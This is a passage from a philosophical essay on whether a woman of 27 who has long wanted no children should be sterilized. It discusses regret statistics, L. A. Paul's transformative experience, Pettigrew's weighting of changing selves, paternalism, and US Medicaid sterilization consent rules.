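Lanphier and Fyfe don't object to all thinking about regret. They distinguish a person who asks herself whether she might regret a choice from one who is asked by somebody else. Asking herself can help her see what she values and what she still needs to find out. If the woman of 27 imagines herself at 50 without children and feels a pang, she has learned something about what she wants now, even though the pang may be a poor prediction of how she will feel then.

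Some writers argue that a doctor who raises the possibility of regret is often expressing his own view of what women should want. They conclude that he should not bring up regret when discussing a woman's consent, though he should listen if she does. The philosophers Katrien Schaubroeck and Kristien Hens are more permissive, and think that someone else may usefully ask "will you regret it?" if the person deciding is well informed, under no pressure, and able to reflect on her own values and commit herself to them.

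The obvious objection is that a doctor could just give the figures. Lanphier and Fyfe reply that:

- regret over not having children isn't a medical fact, and the patient can think about it without a doctor;
- the rates are low, and doctors don't routinely mention regret before other operations that have higher ones;
- researchers' own values affect which kinds of regret they study;
- a rate can't tell a patient whether she will be among the people with regret.

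The point about other operations is a good one, but it supports giving regret figures more evenly as much as it supports giving none. A regret rate can't predict whether a particular patient will regret her choice, but the same is true of infection rates, which surgeons are right to mention. A woman who has just given birth can't learn by examining her values that, among the younger women in CREST, regret was most common after sterilization soon after a birth. She might want to know that before deciding.

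Lanphier and Fyfe also suggest that doctors could tell patients that most people are satisfied with their choice. This is the same statistic framed more positively, since a patient who hears that 94% are satisfied can work out that 6% are not. Their argument is stronger against a doctor who gives no figures and just tells a woman who has thought about it for years, "you'll regret it". This gives her no information, and after the third time it is hard to hear as anything but disapproval.

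### Being glad afterwards

A lack of regret does not prove that someone chose well, either. The woman might say that she should have the operation because she will be glad she did. Harman finds that this kind of reasoning is sometimes good. When she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, Harman realized that she would be glad the next day if she worked. That was a good reason to work, because she would be glad only if working was the better choice.

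Harman imagines a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad it exists, so she will be glad she didn't wait. It still seems clear that she should wait. Her later gladness would be reasonable, but it would come from loving a particular child, whom she has no reason to love before it exists.

The reasoning seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, and to be no worse at judging then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs are meant to be true and the truth about a matter doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change as we come to love different people, so Harman concludes that Reflection for Desires is false.

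Harman argues that having the baby at 14 is unreasonable, even though the girl would be glad of either choice, because her life would go so much better if she waited. If she waited, she would love the child she had later. The choice someone would be more glad of can also be the worse one. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and can barely cope, and a fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. She would be passionately glad of the fifth child if she had it, but only mildly glad that she was sensible if she didn't.

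In *The View from Here* (2013), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace makes the related argument that when we are deeply attached to someone or something, we are committed to affirming what had to happen for it to be part of our lives, including decisions that weren't justified. Suppose the man gets his week-old design on Saturday, soon finds it hideous, and two years later marries the artist, whom he would never have met without the tattoo. He can't wholeheartedly wish he had stayed at home, but that doesn't make the design good or show that he was wise to choose it in a week.

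The woman's gladness could have a similar source. Suppose she has the operation at 27 and adopts a girl at 38, which she wouldn't have done if she could have conceived. She might then be glad of the operation because of her daughter, but this would show nothing about whether it was a good idea at 27. If she is glad because she no longer fears pregnancy, her gladness is better evidence, since that is why she wanted the operation.

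People who decide for others can make the same mistake. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells a story about an old French clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man blessed his father for it, but his gratitude doesn't justify breaking a child's legs. According to Howard, the father's mistake was to consider only how his son would feel with broken legs, and not how he would feel if they were left alone.

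A surgeon who says "you'll thank me for refusing" is in the father's position. If he refuses and she has a child at 34, she will probably love the child and may well thank him, but she would probably also be glad if he operated. The Turnaway Study, which followed Americans for five years after they sought an abortion, found something similar. According to Lanphier and Fyfe, people whom clinics turned away and who raised the child at first regretted not getting the abortion, but the regret faded. That is good for them and their children, but it doesn't show that the clinics were right to refuse. Regret was more common among people who gave up the baby and so didn't have the child at home to grow attached to.

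Reports of gladness may therefore be weaker evidence than reports of regret. Howard suggests in the paper on regret that people are so good at adapting to what they have and avoiding self-blame that when many still express regret, something about the choice was probably bad. Howard also says that psychologists have hardly studied this difference. If it is real, the 94% of young childless women in CREST who never expressed regret include some for whom the operation was a mistake, and the 6% who expressed regret deserve more attention than their number suggests. The same would apply to parents, who have even more reason to be glad of how things turned out.

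## Choices that change what the chooser values

Parents may be glad they had children partly because having them changed what they care about. The 27-year-old woman has to judge motherhood by her current values, without knowing what it would be like or what she would value afterwards. L. A. Paul argues that this makes the usual way of deciding whether to have children irrational, whichever way the person decides.

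### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts from the standard account of rational choice. You list the possible outcomes of each action, estimate how good and how likely each one is, multiply the two numbers, and choose the action with the highest total. Rough values are enough. People thinking about having a child usually follow a loose version of this, imagining life with a child and life without one and choosing whichever seems better. Paul's objection to that method has four steps:

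1. To choose rationally by what two lives would be like, you need at least a rough value for each.
2. You can't know what it is like to have a child of your own until you have one.
3. Without knowing what it is like, you can't give it even a rough value.
4. So a choice based on what you think it would be like is not rational, whichever way you choose.

The second step relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has always lived in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that until then, Mary can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul thinks a childless person is in the same position with parenthood, and that looking after a niece is too different because it doesn't involve pregnancy, birth or the hormonal changes that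 new parents go through.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is epistemically transformative but rarely changes anyone's life. Having a child is usually transformative in both ways, so a prospective parent can't know what it will be like or whether she will still care as much about her career.

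Decision theorists have rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but these rules still require you to know how good or bad the outcomes would be for you. In an unfamiliar restaurant, you can order the steak rather than risk the seafood because you know what decent steak and bad seafood taste like. If you have never tasted anything like Vegemite, you can't say how bad the worst outcome of trying it would be.

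The argument applies only to choices that people base on how they expect an experience to feel. It doesn't apply to a woman who avoids pregnancy because it would endanger her life. But a woman who says she knows she would be unhappy as a mother is guessing how motherhood would feel, and Paul describes that kind of claim as self-deception.

### Learning from other people

Someone deciding whether to have a child could ask parents about it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that we can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. In their mystery box example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, so it is rational to look. They also argue that similar experiences give us partial knowledge of a new one, often enough to estimate how much we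 would like it. Sharadin (2015) agrees that reasonable expectations are enough. For example, parenthood usually means less sleep and less money, and most people know what both are like.

Parents disagree far more than people who have looked in the box. Paul considers what would happen if people relied on the averages anyway. Many studies available in 2015 found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives than people without children, though the psychological results were mixed. By that standard, Sally should not have a child, even though she has always thought one would make her happy. If the averages were reversed, Anne should have a child, even though she has always expected to be miserable as a mother. Paul finds it bizarre that their own feelings would not matter.

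That is a good objection to using one average for everybody, but a person can look for parents who resemble her. Pettigrew proposes treating "having a child and valuing it highly" and "having a child and valuing it little" as separate outcomes, each with its own probability. In Strohmaier and Messerli's illustration, 40% of parents value having children at 2 and 60% at 4, so the expected value is 3.2. The right comparison group for the woman of 27 would be women who firmly wanted no children and had one anyway, but good figures on how they value motherhood would be hard to find.

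Relying on other parents' experience also conflicts with Paul's view of authentic choice. Paul (2019) is right that telling a woman she will be happier as a mother doesn't tell her what being a mother will be like, but she may not need to know. Paul accepts that nobody has to imagine having a leg amputated without anaesthetic before refusing it. A woman horrified by pregnancy might say her case is similar.

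Strohmaier and Messerli describe work by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people's forecasts of their own happiness were wrong about as often for transformative experiences as for ordinary ones. Predicting happiness is easier than knowing what an experience is like, so this finding doesn't refute Paul's second step, but it counts against the third.

Other considerations may settle the choice even if the value of the experience is unknown. Reuter and Messerli (2018), whose method Strohmaier and Messerli explain, give each consideration a weight and score each option on it. Suppose 30% of the woman's decision depends on what raising a child would be like, 40% on keeping time for her work, and 30% on not passing on a genetic illness. If the last two fully favour childlessness, it scores at least 0.7 and having a child at most 0.3, whatever motherhood would be like.

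Reuter and Messerli asked people how much weight they gave each consideration in a choice. People often gave the experience itself so little weight that they could still choose rationally. Critics replied that people may give it little weight because it is hard to judge, not because they think it unimportant.

### Choosing to find out

Paul's own suggested solution is for a person to decide about parenthood by asking whether she wants to find out what it is like and who she would become. Paul calls the value of finding out "revelatory value". Similarly, someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, can't compare its taste with a mango's, but she can know whether she wants to discover it.

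Strohmaier and Messerli argue that this proposal conflicts with Paul's own view of authenticity. Paul thinks an authentic choice requires imagining the outcome from the inside, but a person can want to find out what something is like without being able to imagine it. The proposal also seems to leave out the child's own interests. *Choosing to be changed* objects that choosing for revelation alone ignores moral reasons and the chooser's practical identity, roughly the commitments that make her who she is. Revelation also gives little help when both options would reveal something, and the woman doesn't know what it is like to be 60 and childless either.

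Still, Paul's proposal suits the woman of 27 better than it suits most prospective parents. She can know, without knowing what motherhood is like, that she doesn't want to find out what kind of mother she would be. She has felt this way for ten years, which is direct evidence on the question that Paul thinks should decide the matter. A helper who accepted Paul's view would ask whether she is content never to find out, rather than whether she is sure that she would hate motherhood. Her answer could change if she became curious later.

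### Which option changes her

Since parenthood is Paul's main example, sterilization might seem to leave the woman as she is. After she recovers, she has the same job, the same friends and no child. She has lived this way for years, so she can judge its value from experience.

But refusing the operation doesn't make her a mother. If her contraception works, she carries on as before either way. The immediate choice is between a childless life she can change and one she mostly can't. Refusal leads to Paul's transformative experience only if she has a child by accident or because she later comes to want one.

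If she meets someone at 33 and starts to want a child with him, her values will have changed before any child exists, and neither the operation nor its refusal will have caused the change. In Paul's main case, by contrast, the chosen experience changes the person's values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives examples of both kinds of change. Aneri would come to value conformity more if she joined the police. Fernando can make a binding promise now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. The woman's position is closer to Fernando's, except that he expects to change and she doesn't. In both cases, the decision limits what a later self with different values can do, whatever caused the difference.

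Losing an option can matter even to someone who would never have used it. At 40, a woman who can conceive may feel that she chooses each year to remain childless, while a sterilized woman made that choice once. Some people would miss having the choice, and others would be relieved not to face it again. Paul points out that not having a child also leads to a very different life from having one. At 27, the woman knows what it is like to be childless when many of her friends are too, but not what it is like at 70, when they may have grandchildren. She also doesn't know what it is like to want a child badly and be unable to conceive, which sterilization makes more likely.

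Sterilization preserves a woman's present way of life quite well for some years, but it can't guarantee that she will go on valuing it. Choosing the operation may also change her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that when a person's other reasons don't settle a choice, she can give herself a new reason for one option by committing to it. On this view, a woman who had wavered for years could make herself a childfree person by committing to sterilization, and her choice could be rational even without a record of stable preferences.

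### What a stable wish shows about an unknown life

Paul imagines another woman, Lisa, who has never wanted a child and stays childless only because the statistics favour it. Paul says Lisa has no special insight into how she would have fared as a mother, and that her wish agrees with the evidence only by luck. The same goes for the woman of 27 if her wish rests on what she thinks motherhood would be like. In that case, she has made the same guess for ten years, and repeating it has given her no evidence about whether it is right.

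But her record can show how she values things she already knows, such as quiet evenings or time alone, and how well a childless life has suited her so far. It can also show that she has lasting reasons that don't depend on how motherhood feels. The philosophers Bykvist and Stefánsson use the phrase "texture fetishists" for people who judge an outcome mostly by how it would feel to live through it. Most people care about other things as well, and her long record is better evidence of those concerns than of what holding her own baby would be like.

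Figures from CREST also suggest that people can make lasting choices about parenthood without having experienced it. Young mothers in the study regretted sterilization more often than young women who had never given birth, even though the mothers knew what having a child was like. This doesn't support the idea that a woman has to experience motherhood before she can make a lasting decision against it. The two groups differed in other ways, however, so the comparison doesn't show that experiencing motherhood causes regret.

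If the woman wishes at 36 that she had a child, she still won't know what having one is like. Paul accepts a similar conclusion about people who can't have children. If they grieve because they think a child would have given them the experiences they most wanted, Paul writes, their grief is not rational, though it isn't wrong or blameworthy either. Many people will doubt the argument for this reason, but a doctor who accepts it can't treat the woman's sadness at 36 as better informed about motherhood than her confidence at 27.

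### Adding up past, present and future selves

Even if the woman can estimate the values, she still has to decide which age's values to use, because she may want different things at 17, 27 and 36. Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves who exist at different times, with the present self choosing for them all.

For each way her life might go, she takes the value each of her selves in that life would place on it. She multiplies each value by the weight she gives that self and adds the results. The weights usually sum to 1. If she is unsure how her life will go, she also multiplies each total by the probability she now assigns to that life.

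Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of a man who is considering adoption. He now values a childless life at 12 and being a parent at 8. If he adopts, he will value being a parent at 128. If he doesn't, he will still value a childless life at 12, so its total is 12 however he weights his present and future selves. He gives his present self three quarters of the weight and his future self one quarter. The total for adopting is then ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, so he should adopt, although he would now rather not. The childless life would have the higher total only if he gave his future self less than about 3% of the weight.

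The same method works for the woman's request. This table gives invented values from 0 to 10 for having the operation and for a surgeon's refusal.

| Self | Sterilization | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 8 | 2 |
| Present | 9 | 1 |
| Future, still wanting no children | 9 | 1 |
| Future, wanting a child | 0 | 10 |

Let q be the probability that she comes to want a child. Her future self then has an expected value of 9 − 9q for sterilization and 1 + 9q for refusal. If past, present and future each get a third of the weight, the totals are:

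- sterilization: (8 + 9 + 9 − 9q) / 3 = (26 − 9q) / 3
- refusal: (2 + 1 + 1 + 9q) / 3 = (4 + 9q) / 3

With equal weights, sterilization scores higher than refusal even if she is certain to change, by 5.7 to 4.3. Now suppose that the past and present selves get a weight of 0.1 each and the future self gets 0.8. If q is the probability that she changes, sterilization scores 8.9 − 7.2q and refusal scores 1.1 + 7.2q, so refusal scores higher when q is above about 54%.

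If the future self gets all the weight, refusal wins when q, the chance that the woman comes to want a child, is above 44%. Below that, no set of weights favours refusal. A fair estimate of her chance of regretting the operation seemed to be 3% to 6%, and q is probably not much higher. Among young American women who expected to have no children, about half had one. Even if q were 50%, refusal would win only if the future self got more than seven eighths of the weight, with the rest split equally between the other two. A surgeon who wants to refuse for the sake of her future self therefore has to argue mainly about how likely she is to change, rather than about how much that self should count.

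The result also depends on how strongly the changed self would feel. Suppose she valued refusal at 128, like the new parent in Pettigrew's example, instead of 10. With q at 6% and a weight of 0.8 on the future, sterilization would still score higher, at 8.5 to 7.2. But it is unclear what would justify a figure like 128. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul argued in 2022 that it is hard to compare how much different selves value things, even within one life. Pettigrew tries to solve this by putting the selves' values on a common scale, but whether that works is unsettled.

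### Whether past wishes count

The woman's past wish makes little difference in this example. If she ignores it and weights her present and future selves equally, refusal is the better choice only when q is above 89%. So counting her past wish could change the result only if she were almost certain to change her mind.

Past wishes could matter more when they conflict with present ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this whether or not the desire would last. After it faded, he asked whether it still gave him any reason to write poems. Richard Hare imagined someone offering him a job as an engine-driver, his boyhood ambition, just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

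Brandt's view fits tattoos well. If the man had carried a drawing in his wallet since school but stopped liking it last month, few people would tell him to get it tattooed for the sake of his younger self.

Pettigrew discusses a possible counterexample that Brandt credits to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always wanted to face death without religion, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, which might suggest that his past values still count. Pettigrew argues instead that Bill hasn't changed his values but is tempted to act against them. He supports this with the case of Brenda, an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home, and asks for a priest. Her request seems acceptable because her values really have changed.

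Pettigrew's own argument is based on sacrifice. Roshni's grandmother gave up many of her own interests to educate Roshni, and hoped that she would go to university. Her grandmother has since died, and Roshni is leaning slightly against going. It seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's hopes tip the balance. Pettigrew compares her with Blandine, who gave up time with friends to practise music and study so that she could support herself in a band. Blandine now suddenly wants to study physics, and her schoolwork has helped her get a place. Pettigrew thinks that she may give some weight to the past selves who made those sacrifices, just as Roshni may give some to her grandmother. In the 2022 paper he goes further and says that people should normally give every past self some weight unless its values were morally abhorrent.

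The comparison has a weakness, since Roshni's grandmother never abandoned her hopes and Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves didn't abandon theirs either, but stopped existing while they still held them. This reply works only if we think of her earlier selves as rather like other people, and Paul objects to treating a person's own selves as third parties. Krister Bykvist argued in 2006 that what each self values over time matters, but he has also questioned whether a life divided into selves resembles a group making a joint choice.

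Strohmaier and Messerli attribute to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs the simpler view that people should choose by their present beliefs and values alone. If someone cares about her younger self, that concern is already one of her present values, so adding a separate weight for the past would count it twice. Strohmaier and Messerli also raise the practical problem that people remember poorly how much they valued things. The 8 in the table may therefore reflect the woman's values at 27 more than her values at 17.

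Suppose a woman left a man she loved at 23 because he wanted children, and at 27 she begins to want a child. On Pettigrew's view, she may give that sacrifice some weight, but staying childless won't bring the relationship back. Suppose her past self values sterilization at 8 and refusing it at 2, while her present and future selves value them at 1 and 9. The operation would be justified only if her past self got more than 57% of the weight, and it is hard to see what could justify giving it that much. A surgeon who operated on her because of what she wanted at 23 would be doing something terrible.

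Whether ten years of wanting something should count for more than one depends partly on how we divide a life into selves. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, suggests that a self might last from one change of preferences to the next. If so, the woman who has wanted no children since 17 has been a single self on this matter, and there is no separate past self whose preference could be added to her present one. If each year is instead a separate self with equal weight, her ten past years count for ten times as much as one, but the fifty or more years ahead of her count for far more. Her ten years give her present wish little extra authority under either method.

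### Who may set the weights

Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts few limits on how much weight a person gives each of her selves. He suggests some obligations, though these are closer to moral than to rational ones. She should normally give every self some weight, and may owe more to the selves a decision affects most. Beyond that, she is free to favour the selves she feels closest to.

Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. The woman of 27 might feel the same about a future self who wants a child. On Pettigrew's account, she can give that self little weight, but not zero, because there is nothing abhorrent about wanting a child. She may even owe that self quite a lot, since the operation would affect that self more than any other.

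This doesn't entitle someone else to set the weights for her. Pettigrew's 2022 paper is about government nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. He argues that a nudge towards a life-changing choice is legitimate only if the person's own weighted values would favour it both before and after the choice. If she hasn't decided on her weights, the government needs strong evidence of how she would set them. Otherwise, he argues, a powerful body would be shaping people's ends for them. He accepts that neglecting one's future selves may be partly a moral failing, but points out that governments don't usually use nudges to prevent moral failings such as lying to friends.

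A surgeon or a friend has far less power than a government, so the argument applies to them less strongly. But a surgeon who refuses to operate does more than nudge the patient, because he takes away an option, at least until she finds another surgeon. If he refuses because he gives her future self 80% of the weight and she gives it 30%, he is replacing her view of how she should treat that self with his own. He can avoid this by asking her how much weight she gives it. Her earlier choices may help too, as Pettigrew suggests. If she saves hard for her retirement, for example, she probably doesn't ignore her future selves.

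She might also want to be sterilized because it would bind her later self. Pettigrew compares this to a gambler asking a casino to stop him playing after a certain point. Many philosophers think that taking away options a person would have chosen reduces her autonomy, her ability to direct her own life. Sterilization may reduce the autonomy of the woman at 36 if autonomy belongs to each self separately, but if it belongs to the whole person, she may just be directing her life at 27. Pettigrew leaves open which view is right.

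The gambler's wish to keep playing passes when he leaves the table, and he will probably be glad that the casino stopped him. A wish for a child at 36 could last for years, and the woman might fully endorse it. So if she wants sterilization mainly to stop herself from acting on a later wish for a child, the gambler's example does little to support her case. If she wants it because she has no wish for a child and is tired of worrying about pregnancy, her case doesn't depend on that example. Refusing her would also restrict her autonomy now, whatever she comes to want at 36.

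## When others may refuse, delay or help

A surgeon who replaces the woman's view of her future with his own needs a better reason than his belief that she is wrong. He has one if she hasn't really made a choice, for example because she misunderstood the operation or because someone is forcing her to ask for it. So he has to consider whether she is competent and whether her request is voluntary.

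### Competent and voluntary choices

Consent requires competence, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision. McQueen, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, adds that a competent person needs some values of her own to reason from. On this view, competence depends on how someone reaches a decision, not on what she decides. A surgeon who thinks sterilization at 27 is foolish therefore can't conclude from that alone that his patient is incompetent.

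More demanding decisions require more competence. In McQueen's example, choosing sterilization calls for more self-reflection than choosing the pill, because sterilization is permanent. People can also lose competence temporarily. A woman with severe depression after a birth may be unable to reflect on the values that normally guide her, and a surgeon can reasonably postpone her sterilization until she recovers.

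A choice is voluntary if the person makes it without coercion, deception or pressure that she can't reasonably resist. A competent person can still choose involuntarily, for instance because her husband threatens her. Clinicians can apply pressure too. In the American survey *Healthcare Provider-Based Contraceptive Coercion*, 39% of 1,400 people had at some time felt coerced in their contraceptive care. About 31% had felt pushed towards using contraception and 15% away from it.

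In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the bridge is risky and wants to cross anyway, others should only warn him. Joel Feinberg later developed this into a distinction between soft paternalism, which interferes only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary, and hard paternalism, which overrides informed, voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind.

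Turning away the man with the week-old design because he is drunk is soft paternalism, since he can come back sober on Monday. If the woman understands the operation and nobody is pressuring her, it is hard paternalism for the surgeon to turn her away, however kindly.

Feinberg also held, in *Harm to Self* (1986), that the riskier and less reversible an act is, the more voluntary it must be before others should stand aside. That seems right, but a surgeon who dislikes a patient's choice could use it to raise the standard until nobody meets it. One check is to ask what would satisfy him. If no answer or record the patient could provide would be enough, he isn't testing whether the choice is voluntary.

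Mill made one exception for an irreversible choice. He thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because that person would be using his freedom to give up all of it. This reasoning doesn't apply well to sterilization, because the woman would give up one important option but stay free to run the rest of her life.

### Whether an old wish is more her own

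Someone who rejects hard paternalism can still care that the woman has wanted this for ten years. On the authenticity argument, that duration is evidence, because a wish that has outlasted passing moods and influences is more likely to be her own.

Philosophers disagree about what the evidence should show. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it and to act on it. John Christman instead asks whether she would reject the desire if she saw clearly how she came to have it. Neither test specifies how long she must have had the desire.

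Suppose a 31-year-old woman who has always vaguely planned to have children learns that she has a heart condition that could easily make pregnancy fatal. Within ten days she has seen a second cardiologist, talked to her husband about adoption, and asked for sterilization. Her wish is new, but it passes both tests, since she endorses it and knows exactly where it came from. If a helper required years of evidence, she couldn't possibly provide it.

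A defender of the authenticity argument could fairly reply that her new wish for the operation follows from her old wish to stay alive. But the defender would then be giving up the idea that the helper should ask how long she has wanted the operation.

A deaf woman of 27 has said since she was 15 that she doesn't want children. Throughout her childhood, her parents told her it would be cruel for someone like her to have them. She has held her preference longer than the woman in the running case, but that mostly shows how long she has been under pressure. She may pass Frankfurt's test because her parents also gave her the values she uses to endorse the wish, but she may fail Christman's if seeing how they persuaded her would make her angry. A helper would learn more from one conversation with her without her parents in the room than from hearing the same answer for another five years.

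It doesn't follow that she should be unable to get the operation. Everyone's values come from somewhere, and many people keep some of their parents' values after examining them carefully. A surgeon who refused her for her own good would be one more person telling a deaf woman what to do about having children. It would be better for the surgeon to see her alone, introduce her to deaf parents if she is willing, and then accept her answer.

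Most of the pressure on the original woman of 27, by contrast, has probably been to change her mind, since families and doctors more often urge women to have children than not to. Her ten years are therefore better evidence that the wish is her own than the deaf woman's twelve, though much of that evidence comes from her resisting pressure rather than from the length of time.

### Whether a helper may demand a record

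McQueen wants a patient to reflect on how strong and stable her values are as part of deciding competently. Asking for this reflection is different from requiring her to prove that she has wanted the operation for some number of years.

A record of past preferences can help when someone's competence is in doubt. Suppose a woman asks for sterilization three weeks after her baby has died. She may be deciding out of grief, so a surgeon has good reason to suggest talking again in a few months. Much of the doubt is gone if she still wants the operation then. But if her doctor's notes show that she asked for it before she was pregnant, they may already reduce the doubt somewhat.

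If her competence isn't in doubt, and she understands the operation, has thought about it and is under no pressure, it is harder to see why she should have to show a longer record of wanting it. A longer record could still lower the estimated chance that she will regret the operation, but refusing a competent adult because she might regret her choice is hard paternalism.

The best defence of making everyone wait a little is that surgeons can't always detect grief, pressure or misunderstanding in a twenty-minute appointment, so some patients who seem clear about what they want are not. A short wait would identify a few of these patients, and it would still be soft paternalism, because the aim is to find choices that aren't voluntary.

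I think doubt about whether someone is choosing freely can justify a short wait at most, and only if asking better questions wouldn't work as well. It can't justify telling a woman of 27 to come back at 35, because such doubt rarely takes eight years to settle. A record of stable preferences can strengthen a doubtful case, but a competent adult shouldn't need one.

### Informing, advising, delaying and refusing

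Helpers who have doubts about a person's decision can inform the person, advise against the choice, delay it or refuse to help. These acts need different justifications.

Informing someone needs the least justification, because it takes away none of their options. The fact should matter to the choice, and the person should be free to ignore it. Informing people can also work quickly. *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women* (Borrero, Mosley and colleagues, 2024) tested a web-based guide with 350 American women on Medicaid who were considering sterilization after giving birth. The guide took about 15 minutes. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the women who used it knew that the operation isn't easy to reverse, compared with 39% of those who had only usual care.

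By the last three months of pregnancy, the gap had narrowed to 76% versus 54%, apparently because some women had forgotten. The guide also lowered decisional conflict from 18.7 to 12.7 on a 100-point scale. The trial didn't measure regret, but it suggests that when a patient misunderstands permanence, a surgeon should first try explaining it properly.

A helper who advises against a choice adds his own judgment. A friend needs little justification for saying "I think this is a mistake", provided he means it and then drops the subject. The same words carry more weight from a surgeon, because he also controls whether the operation happens, and they become pressure if he repeats them at every appointment.

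Advice should also fit the person. Holly Brockwell, for example, couldn't use a copper IUD because of an allergy. According to McQueen, one doctor suggested that her partner have a vasectomy instead. That might suit some couples, but it wouldn't protect her from pregnancy if the relationship ended.

Delay takes an option away for a while, so the helper should be able to name the doubt that time would settle. For example, the helper might ask someone who is drunk to come back sober tomorrow. Telling someone to think it over identifies no such doubt if she has been thinking about the decision since school. A delay also needs an end date, or it amounts to a refusal. Even a well-chosen delay is justified only if it would prevent enough regret to outweigh the wait.

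Refusing to help someone for their own good needs the strongest reason, such as that the person is being coerced, lacks the competence to decide, or still misunderstands the decision after every attempt to explain it. Helpers also refuse for their own reasons. A surgeon may lack the skill for a particular operation, and a tattoo artist may not want her name attached to a design she finds ugly. These refusals aren't paternalistic, because neither helper is claiming to know better than the customer what would be good for him.

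Some surgeons say they refuse in order to do no harm, since sterilization stops a healthy part of the body from working. McQueen replies that harming someone means setting back her interests, and that an operation that serves a patient's settled plans doesn't obviously do that. The reply works for the loss of fertility, though less well for surgical complications, which are rare but can harm a woman whatever her plans are.

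### The surgeon and the friend

A surgeon who sterilizes the woman performs the irreversible act himself. He cuts into her body and is responsible for any mistakes, so he has to satisfy himself that her consent is valid. He is also usually the last person who can notice that something is wrong.

A friend who helps her find a surgeon and write the letter needs much less certainty than the surgeon does, because the surgeon can still catch the mistake if the friend has misjudged her. The friend shouldn't try to assess her competence. That is the surgeon's job, and he would do it badly. Unlike the surgeon, though, he may have known her at 22. If he remembers that she cried over a friend's baby that year, he should tell her so rather than secretly write a weaker letter.

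A helper can leave the checking to someone else only if someone competent will actually do it later. A friend who drives a drunk man to a tattoo studio can't assume that the artist will send him home. Helping also becomes more serious the more directly it brings about the act. Giving someone a surgeon's name is a small contribution, but lying to the surgeon about that person's medical history would remove the check that makes it reasonable to help.

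The surgeon's refusal also matters more. A woman whose friend won't help with the letter can ask another or write it herself, but she can't operate on herself. McQueen accepts that patients have no general right to demand a treatment, only a right to refuse one. But doctors already provide the pill and IUDs on request, and women depend on them for contraception, so McQueen argues that a competent woman may expect them to agree to sterilization too. A doctor who objects on grounds of conscience should refer her to one who will do it. This seems a good compromise where other surgeons are nearby, but if the next one is 300 miles away, a referral may not be much better than a refusal.

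### Rules that turn stability into a test

Governments sometimes impose a fixed waiting period on everyone. The American waiting period for sterilizations covered by Medicaid began as a response to abuse. In 1973, a federally funded clinic in Alabama arranged the sterilization of two Black sisters aged 12 and 14, whose mother couldn't read and had signed the consent form with an X. The Latina Institute, an advocacy group, says that the Indian Health Service had sterilized an estimated 25,000 Native American women without informed consent by 1975. Other women were threatened with deportation or with losing their benefits or children.

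The government introduced a standard consent form in 1976, according to Chiang and colleagues. The original wait was 72 hours, and the government extended it to 30 days in 1978, as Medical Xpress (2014) reports. Under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), Medicaid pays for a sterilization only if:

- the patient was at least 21 when she consented;
- no court has declared her mentally incompetent, and she isn't in a prison or mental hospital;
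- she didn't sign during labour, while seeking or having an abortion, or while alcohol or drugs affected her awareness;
- between 30 and 180 days have passed since she signed.

The wait drops to 72 hours for a premature birth or emergency abdominal surgery. Patients had previously been threatened with losing benefits if they refused the operation, so the form opens with a notice that they won't lose any.

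The rule is an odd test of stability. The 30 days start when a woman signs, so someone who has wanted the operation for ten years waits as long as someone who thought of it yesterday. Either woman passes if she doesn't withdraw her consent. If she can't get a date for surgery within 180 days, her consent expires and she has to sign again, even if her wish is as firm as ever.

The rule makes more sense as protection against coercion. It stops a nurse from getting a woman in labour to sign a form and having her sterilized an hour later. A month also gives a woman time to get away from whoever was pressing her, which three days in the same hospital might not. But the rule covers only operations that Medicaid pays for, and the Latina Institute describes continued abuse in California prisons between 2006 and 2013.

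The form also doesn't reliably inform people, since 34% of readers still thought the operation was reversible. In *Use of a low-literacy informed consent form to improve women's understanding* (2011), a randomized trial with 201 women, the share who understood that sterilization is permanent was about 16 percentage points higher with a plainer version of the form.

In *Updated recommendations for updating the federal sterilization consent policy and process* (2023), the Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access proposed cutting the wait back to 72 hours, lowering the minimum age to 18, and making consent valid for a year. It had consulted 19 experts and two panels of community members. The government reissued the consent form in 2025, but consent still lasts only 180 days, according to NC Medicaid's *Updated Sterilization Consent Form* (2025). The Oklahoma Health Care Authority (December 2025)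 proposed dropping the form and the wait for medically necessary sterilizations while keeping both for elective ones.

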